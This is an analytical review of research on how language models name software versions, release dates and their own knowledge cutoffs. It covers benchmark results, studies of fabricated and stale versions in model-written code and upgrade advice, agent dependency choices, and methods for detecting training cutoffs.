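The scores in the middle column are less reliable. Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 did worse on the month and year than on the full date, even though a correct full date includes the correct month and year. The requested format or the program that read the dates may have caused this, so it is safer to compare years with full dates.

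Wallat and colleagues also looked at the size of Llama 3.1's errors. The model named the exact year for 53% of the events, and it tended to give dates that were too recent. Most of its answers were fairly close, but a few were far off, the worst by more than 300 years, so an average error would not show how close most of them were.

In a related test, the researchers asked whether one event happened before another. GPT-4 was right 86.6% of the time when the events were 100 years apart, but only 53.5% of the time when they were in the same year, barely better than chance. Someone who asks whether a library's release came before or after a security fix in another project is often asking about events only weeks apart. Ordering releases within a single series is easier because the version numbers give the order.

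The direction of the question also mattered. The researchers asked questions such as who held an office in a given year, then reversed them to ask when that person held it. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, but got both directions right for only 16.5%. A model may therefore be able to name the Ruby release of November 2022 but not to date Ruby 2.7.7, or the reverse.

Current models probably do better on all of this, but these events were important enough for Wikipedia's year pages, and most bug-fix releases are far more obscure. The results suggest that a correct year in a release date is weak evidence that the month and day are also correct.

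### Questions that the tests leave out

SimpleQA's rules allow questions about when a particular version came out, but not about which version is the latest. Wei and colleagues also barred trainers from adding "as of 2023" to get round this, because they thought it would make the dataset contrived. Cheng and colleagues accept facts tied to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Their rules would allow a question about which Python release was newest on a given day, although none of their published examples is like this.

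In AA-Omniscience, the version number is often part of the question. Jackson and colleagues require each question to include the context needed to answer it, and give version numbers as an example. One question is about which option in version 3.8 or later of CPython, the standard implementation of Python, has the same effect as a certain setting. The version is given, so a model only needs to know the option. The answer to the NumPy question is a version, but it is the release that introduced a feature, which doesn't change. The filters also removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on one particular source.

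The test also included few recent facts. Fewer than 2% of the original 6,000 questions required information that first became public in 2025, so the test barely measured a model's knowledge of the latest releases, where stale answers are most likely.

Some tests do cover changing facts. FreshQA, mentioned by Wei and colleagues, covers fast-changing knowledge, but Haas and colleagues group it with tests of how well models use search. LLMLagBench uses questions about news events to find where a model's knowledge ends. No published test appears to include direct questions about release dates and current versions and score those answers separately.

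### How to test versions and release dates directly

Package registries make such a test fairly easy to build. A program could use PyPI's upload times to produce an answer key for thousands of Python releases. The testers would save a dated copy of the registry with the results. They could accept either the upload date or the date of the maintainer's announcement, to avoid penalising a model when the two differ by a day.

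Ruby 2.7, the series in the small test from May 2024, shows which questions would be useful:

- *When did Ruby 2.7.7 come out?* The testers can measure the error in days.
- *Which 2.7 release was the newest on 1 January 2023?* The answer is 2.7.7 and will never change. The testers could write a similar question for any date.
- *What is the newest 2.7 release?* This is what users actually ask. If a model does much worse on it than on the version with a date, it has the knowledge but fails to work out which date matters.
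- *When did Ruby 2.7.9 come out?* There was no such release, so the model should say so or abstain. Any date is an invention.

Existing tests would mark both wrong answers from May 2024 only as incorrect, while a better marking scheme would record what was wrong with each. The first three rows below show the correct answer and the two wrong answers the models gave. The other rows are invented for comparison.

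| Answer to "What is the newest 2.7 release?" | Mark for the version | Mark for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7.8, 30 March 2023 | Correct | Correct |
| 2.7.7, 21 March 2023 (Llama) | Stale, one release behind | 117 days late |
| 2.7.6, 12 April 2022 (ChatGPT-4) | Stale, two releases behind | Correct for 2.7.6 |
| 2.7.9 | Fabricated | None given |
| "2.7.6, as of October 2022" | True on the date stated | None given |
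| "I don't know" | Abstained | Abstained |

The fifth answer deserves credit because Ruby 2.7.6 was the newest release of the series in October 2022, and the user can see from the reply that the information may be out of date. If the test scored it the same as a plain "2.7.6", developers would have no reason to teach models to add the date.

Testers should count stale and fabricated answers separately because a fabricated version usually fails at installation and a stale one doesn't. How heavily to penalize each depends on the user, so a single penalty would hide information users need. Abstentions should score zero, as they do in AA-Omniscience, and testers should tell the model this in advance.

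Some correct answers may be guesses extrapolated from earlier versions. To check for this, testers could flag any release that came out after the model's training data ended and compare the model with a simple program that takes the last release before the cutoff and raises one part of its version number. If the model does no better than the program on recent releases, its correct answers there aren't good evidence of knowledge.

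The choice of libraries would also affect the results. A sample should include popular and obscure libraries, and some with date-based or four-part version numbers. The testers shouldn't remove questions that are easy for current models, because then the score would no longer estimate how often models are wrong. Cheng and colleagues' 2,104 questions gave a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 300 questions for each group of libraries, the margin would be about six points, small enough to reveal a large difference between popular libraries and obscure ones.

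## Version numbers written by models, checked against package registries

Several teams have checked the version numbers in code or upgrade advice written by models. They extract each library's name and version number and look them up in a package registry. The model picks a version as part of another task, so a wrong number can enter a project without anyone having asked which release is newest.

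In the most detailed of these studies, Wang and colleagues gave ten models their PinTrace set of 1,000 programming tasks. They sent the tasks through an API rather than a coding agent, so the versions the models wrote reflect what was in their weights.

### How PinTrace works

The tasks are real questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Wang and colleagues selected Python questions posted from 2020 onwards whose accepted answer contained code and used at least one outside library. They kept only libraries with at least one entry in a public database of security flaws, which left about 406,000 questions. From these they drew 1,000, spreading them over as many libraries as they could. The final set covers 267 libraries, but a few still appear far more often than the rest, including pandas (142 tasks), NumPy (123) and the web framework Django (88). About three-quarters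 of the questions date from 2020 to 2022.

Each model answered every question under two sets of instructions. The first required a comment with a version number after every line that imports a library. The second required a separate requirements.txt, the file in which Python projects list the libraries to install. A program then extracted the versions and checked PyPI to see whether each release existed.

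Both sets of instructions included a request for versions, but most models gave them far more often in comments than in requirements files. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of library uses in comments and for 6% in requirements files, where it usually listed only the library's name. Qwen3-30B, the smallest model, gave versions more often in requirements files. The table shows the share of library uses with a version, then the share of those versions that failed the PyPI check.

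| Model | Comments: version given | Comments: invalid | File: version given | File: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72% | 10% | 46% | 1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91% | 12% | 19% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 14% | 51% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 14% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94% | 17% | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62% | 17% | 43% | 3% |
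| Llama 4 Scout | 58% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 21% | 59% | 8% |

### How many versions were fabricated

In the comments, 2,998 library uses failed the check. In 2,757 of them, the version followed the library's numbering pattern but did not match a valid release on PyPI. In the other 241, the library's name failed, often because the model used the name that appears in code (scikit_learn) instead of the one on PyPI (scikit-learn). Some of those 241 are the researchers' errors, because their list for translating between the two kinds of name has gaps.

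MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each wrote the shortened OpenCV version, opencv-python 4.8.0, 16 times, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote it 14 times. Three models from two companies dropped the last part of the same version number, which looks more like a shared tendency than three independent errors.

Wang and colleagues report an invalid rate of 11.2%, but they divide by all library uses, including those for which the model wrote no version. They don't publish the total number of versions written in the comments, which comes to about 19,990 when the rows of their results table are added up. The 2,757 fabricated versions are about 14% of that total.

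The choice of denominator also reverses Qwen3-30B's ranking. In the paper's text, it has the lowest invalid rate of the ten models, 7.3%. But it left out the version almost three times out of four, and 21% of the versions it wrote were invalid, the highest rate in the table, while GPT-5.4 had the lowest.

A small part of the 14% may be real releases that were yanked, because the check rejected those as well as fabricated versions. Wang and colleagues don't say how many were yanked.

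Models made far fewer errors in requirements files, where the same kind of sum gives about 280 invalid versions out of roughly 9,780, or 3%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their method. When a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release, which is valid by definition. But the percentages in their table only make sense as shares of the versions that models wrote (GPT-5.4's 98.86% validity, for example, is 174 out of 176), so the filled-in versions can't explain the gap.

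Two other explanations seem more likely. A requirements file can contain a range, such as "1.24 or later", which doesn't depend on one exact release. And a model that can leave versions out may omit the ones it is least sure of. If so, the 14% results partly from requiring a number every time. Nobody has tested this by giving the models an explicit way to decline.

### A few old releases, chosen again and again

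When models named real versions, they mostly named the same few. Across all ten models, 75% of the versions given in comments for the requests library were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For djangorestframework, an add-on to Django, 73% were 3.14.0. NumPy 1.24.3 and Django 4.2.0 each made up 43% of the versions given for their libraries. Frequent mentions of these versions in old text would produce this pattern.

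The study didn't compare the models with human programmers. Programmers copy version numbers too, and requirements files that people wrote in the same months might also cluster on a few versions. The clustering is strong evidence that the models share a bias, but it doesn't show that they are more prone to it than the people whose files they learned from.

The favourites are also old. Wang and colleagues took the release date of every version in the comments, found the median for each model, and compared it with the model's knowledge cutoff. The median version was between 9 and 31 months older than the cutoff. These are the five models for which they give enough detail to set the dates side by side:

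| Model | Median release date | Cutoff used | Where the cutoff came from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | July 2023 | April 2024 | The model's own answer | 9 months |
| GPT-5.4 | about April 2024 | August 2025 | OpenAI | 16 months |
| Qwen3-30B | May 2023 | December 2024 | The model's own answer | 19 months |
| Qwen3-235B | March 2023 | December 2024 | The model's own answer | 21 months |
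| Qwen3.5-397B | June 2023 | January 2026 | The model's own answer | 31 months |

Kimi K2.5 has the shortest lag of all ten models and Qwen3.5 the longest, yet their median versions came out only a month apart. Almost all of the difference in lag comes from their cutoffs, which are taken from the models' own answers.

Both answers are hard to believe. In the news-event tests described earlier, Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, showed knowledge of some events up to January 2025. If K2.5's data reach at least that far, its lag is about 18 months or more, not nine. Qwen3.5's answer seems too late, because Alibaba released the model on 15 February 2026 and a January cutoff would have left only a few weeks to finish training and testing. With a cutoff in mid-2025, its lag would be about 24 months. With both corrections, the lags of the five models in the table would range from 16 to 24 months,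 and most of the apparent difference between them would disappear.

The finding that the models lag behind their training cutoffs doesn't depend on these doubtful dates. GPT-5.4's cutoff comes from OpenAI, and the median version the model wrote was still 16 months older than that cutoff.

The lag isn't simply a result of the models choosing versions that were current when each question was posted. The median versions in the table all date from 2023 or later, after most of the questions were posted. The age of the questions could still have led the models to choose somewhat older versions, but the 40 tasks from 2025 are too few to settle this.

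A few versions had the opposite problem and were released after the model's cutoff. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 named none of these. In the other models, their share ranged from almost zero to 3.75%, with Kimi K2.5 highest at 95 cases. The most widespread was NumPy 2.2.5, which six models named.

Wang and colleagues interpret all such cases as extrapolation. But if Kimi K2.5's training data ran into 2025, the model could have learned many of its 95 from that data. The count also excludes failed extrapolations, which are among the 2,757 fabrications, so it doesn't show how often models extrapolate.

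### Vulnerable versions, including some that no model chose

Wang and colleagues also looked up each version in the database of security flaws. When models wrote versions in comments, 37% to 56% of each model's tasks included at least one release with a known flaw, and most of the flawed releases were rated high or critical. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the flaws were public before its stated cutoff.

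The researchers included in PinTrace only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so a random sample of Python libraries would give lower rates than these.

A more serious problem is that some of the "specified" versions came from the researchers. The most common flawed release in their results is Django 6.0.1, counted 400 times across all ten models. That release came out in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's August 2025 cutoff, but the same study reports that GPT-5.4 named no version newer than its cutoff. These two results can't both be true if GPT-5.4 wrote all the versions attributed to it.

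Filling in missing versions probably caused the contradiction. Where a model wrote no version, the program assigned the newest release as of February 2026, and the formal definition of the vulnerability rate includes those assigned versions. The program would then have assigned Django 6.0.1 wherever a model wrote plain "django". Flask 3.1.2, another recent release high on the list, may have got there in the same way.

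Qwen3-30B's results show how large this distortion can be. The model wrote about 570 valid versions in comments, but the study reports 565 vulnerable versions and a vulnerability rate of 32.85%, which implies a total of about 1,720. So at least roughly two-thirds of the versions used to calculate that rate were never in the model's output. GPT-5.4 wrote a version 95% of the time, so the distortion must be small for that model, and its figure of 46% of tasks is among the more trustworthy ones.

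Requests 2.31.0 and djangorestframework 3.14.0 were far from the newest releases in February 2026, so the program can't have supplied them. Both have known flaws, and at least nine of the ten models named them.

Moving to a slightly newer release often wouldn't avoid known flaws. Of the 1,289 different flawed releases in the results, only 63 had a flaw-free alternative with the same major version number. For the rest, a programmer would have to move to another major version, which may break the code, or change libraries.

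### Failed installs and the neighbouring-version experiment

A version can exist and still fail to install. Wang and colleagues tried to install each task's libraries in a fresh copy of Python 3.12. With versions in comments, installation failed in 124 of the 1,000 tasks for GPT-5.4 and in 472 for Qwen3-235B, with the other models in between. The most common cause was that two libraries required incompatible versions of a third. Many old releases also failed because they needed distutils, a component that Python 3.12 no longer includes.

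The failure rate therefore depends on the Python version as well as the model. On a second set of tasks, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's answers that installed and passed an automatic code check fell from 91% under Python 3.10 to 34% under 3.12. The package versions it chose suited Python releases from a few years earlier.

To find out whether the version or the code was at fault, the researchers took tasks that had failed to install and whose versions had no known flaws. They left the code unchanged and replaced the failing versions with ones up to three releases earlier or later, trying at most 40 combinations per task. If a replacement installed, the original version must have been at fault.

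The swap fixed the installation in 17% of GPT-5.4's eligible tasks and in 55% of Qwen3-30B's. Across all ten models, it worked in 746 of 1,657 tasks, or 45% (a sum from the study's table). In 526 tasks, or 32% of the total, the code also passed the automatic check. Only five of the repaired tasks gained a new security flaw.

Wang and colleagues conclude that version choice is the primary cause of the failures. The experiment proves this for 45% of them but leaves the rest unresolved, because a search of three releases either way would miss a library that needed a much newer version, and the cap on combinations would miss other cases. The 45% is therefore a minimum, and the true share is probably higher.

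The result is even weaker for GPT-5.4, where only 64 tasks qualified and the swap repaired 11 of them. GPT-5.4 had fewer failures than most models, and its failures were harder to fix.

### Upgrade advice and the trade between inventing and doing nothing

PinTrace let the models choose any version, so a model uncertain about recent releases could name a well-known old one. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source libraries, left less room for this by telling models which version of a library a project was using and asking which version to move to.

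Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* covers 36,870 such recommendations by GPT-5. The company took the libraries from business applications it had scanned between June and August 2025, according to the appendix to its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). The libraries came from PyPI, npm for JavaScript, Maven for Java and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. GPT-5 had to return a version, a level of confidence and a short reason.

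The recommended version didn't exist in 27.76% of cases (just over 10,000). That is about twice the rate in PinTrace and three times GPT-5.4's. Differences between the models and the many obscure libraries in business applications may explain part of the difference, but the question probably matters too. A request for an upgrade pushes the model towards the most recent releases, which it has the least information about. This can lead a model that would give an outdated version if free to choose to make one up when it has to name something newer.

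GPT-5's stated confidence was informative:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 19.2% |
| Low | 12,048 | 47.4% |

GPT-5's confidence ratings roughly indicated which answers were risky, but very few answers were safe. A project that accepted only high-confidence answers would have avoided nearly all the fabrications, but would have had answers for fewer than 4% of its libraries. Accepting medium-confidence answers as well would have covered two-thirds of the libraries, with 18% fabricated.

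Some of the versions that did exist were more dangerous than invented ones. GPT-5 recommended color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, two JavaScript releases that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. According to Sonatype, the attack happened after the model's training data ended. If the attackers published those releases themselves, the training data can't have included them, and GPT-5 must have produced the version numbers by continuing each series. Checking only whether a version exists could have let these malicious releases through.

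The company then tested six more models on the same components. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, which Digital Today dates to March 2026, covers about 258,000 recommendations by all seven models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each invented about a quarter of the versions they recommended. The best of the newer models, which include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, invented about 6%.

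Over the same period, advice to stay on the current version rose from about 17% of recommendations to about 33%. Subtracting both shares from the total gives the advice that remains:

| Out of 100 recommendations (approximate) | Older models | Best newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the current version | 17 | 33 |
| Move to a version that doesn't exist | 25 | 6 |
| Move to a version that exists | 58 | 61 |

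The share of usable upgrades hardly changed. Sonatype concludes that the newer models didn't learn which versions exist and only became more cautious. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Among recommendations to change version, the fabricated share fell from about 30% to about 9%. That could happen because the newer models declined to recommend a change in the cases they would have got wrong, or because they had learned about more releases and also became more cautious about other libraries. Every model received the same components, so Sonatype could settle this by checking the newer models' output for the libraries where GPT-5 had invented versions, but it doesn't report that comparison.

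We should also expect newer models to know more about these components, which all come from the summer of 2025, because later models probably learned from later text. A release that was too new for Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have been well documented by the time Anthropic trained Opus 4.6. The company that ran the test would have to repeat it with recent components to find out whether newer models know more about recent releases too.

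The harm from the extra caution is also less clear than Sonatype suggests. Sonatype stresses that the most cautious models left 800 to 900 high or critical flaws in place by advising no change. But 93% to 95% of that advice concerned versions with no known flaws, and some libraries had no newer version to move to. Opus 4.6 advised keeping 603 components with a serious flaw, under 2% of the 37,000.

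Some of those cases involved severe security flaws. Four of the seven models advised staying on releases 15.3 to 15.5 of Next.js, a widely used web framework, even though a flaw in those releases lets an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Three advised keeping versions of the Python library deepdiff that have a flaw of the highest possible severity, which release 8.6.1 fixes.

The overall effect of caution is hard to judge because Sonatype gives two sets of totals for what appears to be the same quantity, the number of serious flaws that remain after a project follows all of a model's advice. In one set, the newest models do best, with about 4,100 to 4,200 flaws against 5,300 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that caution does no harm. In the other, the totals run from about 10,800 to 14,300 and GPT-5 does best, which suggests that caution leaves more flaws in place.

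Sonatype sells the remedy it recommends, a service called Sonatype Guide that gives models current data on versions and flaws. This commercial interest matters little for the fabrication rates but more for the security comparisons, which use Sonatype's own severity scores and treat its own method of choosing upgrades as the standard. The fabrication rates come from a simple lookup, although Sonatype used its own copy of the registry data.

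### Versions chosen by coding agents

PinTrace and the Sonatype studies tested models that had to answer from memory. A coding agent can look up a version, and if it invents one, the installation fails and the agent sees the error. Three academic studies have looked at agents, one with set tasks and two with real projects.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) had two agents each do 60 tasks three times and recorded whether the library versions they chose were the latest. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tasks covered six software ecosystems, and none of the prompts named a library. One, for example, asked for a project that does heavy matrix computations, leaving the agent to choose NumPy. The researchers also built a tool that blocks outdated versions, but the runs described here did not use it.

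Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it used the expected library (29%), and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). The averages hide enormous differences:

| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5: stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: stale runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
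| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

How often the agents wrote stale versions depended on the tools available. In Python and JavaScript, they mostly ran a command that finds the newest release and writes it into the project, so what they remembered didn't matter. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs on a project's code, has no such command, so both agents typed the version from memory every time. For instance, they wrote version 4 of a standard component called checkout when version 7.0.1 was out. When GitHub Actions is excluded, the stale rate falls to 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek.

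The two agents differ most on Maven. It has no convenient command either, but an agent can query the registry before it writes the file. Opus 5.5 did so in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly for one framework, and wrote the other versions from memory. In all three runs of one task, it wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit when the latest was 6.1.3. Much of Opus 5.5's advantage here may therefore come from checking more often, regardless of what it remembers.

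Looking up versions didn't always work. DeepSeek twice used a Maven search service with an outdated index. In another run, it found that the newest release of a MySQL library was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Sharma and colleagues count any version other than the latest as stale, even when an older one was a reasonable choice. Both agents sometimes chose an older release on purpose, because the newest needed a later version of Go than the machine had, or because the project had to run on a very old version of Java. The study gives no separate count of fabricated versions.

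*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to dependency lists in real projects, made by agents and people. The changes came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. For each added or updated library, the study checked whether the chosen version had a flaw that was already public when the pull request appeared. Agents chose such a version 2.46% of the time, and people did so 1.64% of the time.

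A repaired release was already available for 87% of the agents' flawed choices and 83% of the people's. Reaching a repaired release required a new major version for 37% of the agents' flawed choices, compared with 13% of the people's. This difference is consistent with models remembering old releases, though the study didn't measure the age of the versions directly.

The human and agent figures aren't directly comparable. People made almost ten dependency changes per pull request on average and agents fewer than two (calculated from the study's totals), so they were probably doing different kinds of work. Some of the human pull requests may have been routine updates, which would also help explain why people removed about three times as many flaws as they introduced, while agents introduced slightly more than they removed. Singla and colleagues treat the human figures as context, not a controlled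 comparison.

The agents' 2.46% is also far below the rates in PinTrace, but the gap doesn't show how much safer agents are than models working from memory, because the two studies measure different things. PinTrace includes only libraries with a record of flaws, counts flaws discovered up to February 2026, and reports the share of tasks with at least one flawed version. Singla and colleagues include all libraries, count only flaws known at the time, and report the share of individual choices that were flawed.

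*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used the same collection to measure how often agents state a version. Of 26,760 pull requests by agents, only 1.3% added a new library, and 75.0% of the added libraries came with a version or version range. The share was 100% for TypeScript and Go, 82.5% for Python and 46.9% for C#.

Those figures need care, because the two studies disagree about how often agents add libraries. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 additions, while Singla and colleagues classed 45% of 53,277 changes by agents as additions, or about 24,000. The second study covered more languages, but that seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. The studies probably also used different rules for reading the files. Twist and Zhang's count looks low for TypeScript, where they found that only nine of 7,480 pull requests added any libraries.

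Neither study checked whether the versions exist, so the rate of fabricated versions in agents' real work is still unknown. It is probably well below PinTrace's 14%, since an agent that tries to install an invented release gets an error and can correct it before anyone sees the pull request, while a stale version gives no such warning. Both problems could be measured from public data with the check PinTrace already uses, which is to look up each version in the registry and see whether it existed on the day the agent wrote it and how many newer releases there were.

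## Tests of where a model's knowledge ends

Wang and colleagues needed to know when a model's training data ended to work out how far its versions lagged behind those data, but for several models they had only the model's own answer. Researchers can measure the date instead. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, looked for the dated version of a Wikipedia article that a model predicts best. (This Cheng is not the Cheng of the FACTS Leaderboard.) Pęzik and colleagues, in LLMLagBench, asked models about news events and looked for the date at which their scores fall. Neither team tested software releases, so their results apply only partly to version numbers.

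### How well a model predicts old and new pages

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a web page names the newest Ruby 2.7 release. It has 2.7.7 until 30 March 2023 and 2.7.8 afterwards. These are invented probabilities for a model that has mostly seen the older page:

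| | Older page (2.7.7) | Newer page (2.7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| "2.7" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last digit | 0.625 | 0.005 |
| Product | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 10 |

The model predicts the older page much better, so its knowledge of this page fits the period before 30 March 2023.

A single digit matters far less in a longer passage. Spread over 512 tokens, the same change would raise perplexity by only about 1%, which is why the method needs many documents. Cheng and colleagues proceeded as follows:

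1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the lowest month as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

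The rescaling allows different models to be plotted together, but it also makes shallow dips look as deep as steep ones. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates, because the lowest point is not always sharp. Still, the lowest point stayed in the same place when they used as few as 100 articles, and when they compared small and large models from the same family.

For three models that learned only from the Pile, a public collection of text, the method worked very well. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three models predicted the March 2020 articles best. Other models were years behind their data:

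| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Last web crawl used | Best-predicted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajamas | March 2023 | January 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None | February 2023 | About January 2020 |

RedPajamas's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted articles as they stood almost four years earlier. All these models are old, but their developers published or described the training data, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause.

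### Old copies in new data

The researchers indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text and searched it for copies of each article. They counted a document as a copy if changing at most 20% of it would turn it into one of the article's monthly versions, and assigned it to the month it matched most closely. In RedPajamas' data, more than 80% of the copies came from before 2023. The model's perplexity was lowest for versions from around mid-2019, and most of the copies from web crawls also dated from then.

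One cause is that new web crawls contain old pages. Most developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a copy of part of the web every few weeks. A crawl from 2023 includes many versions of Wikipedia articles, some dating back to 2016, because it picks up copies on other sites. FalconRW's developers left out everything from wikipedia.org, but their data still contained Wikipedia articles from other sites.

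The other cause is that developers fail to remove duplicates. They run programs to do this, but some of the programs miss copies that differ only slightly. FalconRW's data contained two copies of a passage on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. Two copies of the article on Natalie Portman in C4, another public collection, differed only in their line breaks. RedPajamas' crawl data even had ten identical copies of a passage about Adam Sandler.

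Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's builders deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A second version of Pythia, trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, had no sharp low point in March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, since the two models were trained on the same sources and their training data differed mainly in how often each text appeared.

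Libraries probably have the same problem, since old tutorials and copied dependency lists also stay online. The earlier example with versions A, B and C assumed that a model favours the version it has seen most often, and something very similar happens with Wikipedia articles in real training data.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on New York Times articles, using 500 from each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. The rise is consistent with that cutoff, but the pandemic also filled the news at that time and was absent from their training data. Because every model in this test had data ending by 2020, the test could not show whether the articles themselves had become harder to predict.

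### News questions and sudden drops

The perplexity method needs the probability that a model assigns to every token of a chosen text. Researchers can compute these probabilities if they can download the model's weights, even when the training data are secret, but companies that sell access to a model seldom provide the probabilities. LLMLagBench needs only the model's answers, so it also works for Claude, Gemini and Grok.

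Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those on the same story. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote about 8,400 candidate questions, and the researchers kept 1,713, around seven a week. They rejected questions that people could have answered before the event, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They judged it suitable to ask when the actor Adan Canto died (8 January 2024).

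Each model is told to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 compares the reply with the reference answer and gives 2 points for full agreement, 1 for partial agreement and 0 for none. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two people (0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

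An algorithm called PELT then divides the scores, in date order, into stretches with different averages. It adds a penalty for each division, so it divides only where that makes the averages fit the scores much better. In an invented example, the ten scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their average is 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 8. Dividing them after the fifth score gives averages of 1.8 and 0.2 and reduces the sum to 1.6. With a penalty of 3, the total is 4.6, which is still less than 8, so the algorithm marks a changepoint there. Another division could reduce the sum by at most 1.6 but would add another penalty of 3, so the algorithm makes no more divisions.

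PELT can find several drops in one model, or none. Pęzik and colleagues contrast this with CutoffBench, an automated test that uses sports results and financial data and assumes a single cutoff.

In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 identifies replies that refuse or evade the question. Comparing the refusal rates before and after a drop helps show whether the model started giving wrong answers or stopped answering.

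### Detected, declared and self-reported cutoffs

| Model | Declared | Self-reported | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
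| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |

Grok 4 is the clearest case. It averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 until late 2024, when its scores collapsed and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The drop fits xAI's declared cutoff, while the model's own answer was a year too early. (Pęzik and colleagues give that answer as November 2023 in their text and October 2023 in their table.)

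Pęzik and colleagues list a declared cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024. The detected drop is therefore nine months before the declared date, not ten. On Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard, which is newer than their paper, the model's monthly scores fall gradually, averaging about 0.27 in the first half of 2024, 0.20 in the second half and 0.11 in 2025. The training data could well run to June 2024 but contain little about the last months before then.

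Declared cutoffs agree with the measurements more often than self-reported ones do. Of the 22 models in the paper with a single declared date, 12 have a declared date within three months of the last detected drop, while only 8 report a date that close themselves. Only one declared date, for Cohere's Command R+, is more than a year from the last drop, compared with at least 8 self-reported dates.

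The models' own answers also tend to be too early. Of the 34 models with a detectable drop, 21 reported a cutoff earlier than their last drop and nine reported a later one. Seven models gave September or October 2021 in at least one answer, although only GPT-3.5 Turbo had a declared cutoff in either month.

Some of the declared dates are doubtful too. The July 2025 date that Pęzik and colleagues list for Kimi K2 comes from another company's website, not from Moonshot, the developer. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a list on a personal website, gives December 2024, a date taken from a company that resells access to the model. That is much closer to the detected drop in January 2025. For Jamba Large 1.7, Pęzik and colleagues found two declared cutoffs, one of which is later than the release date they list.

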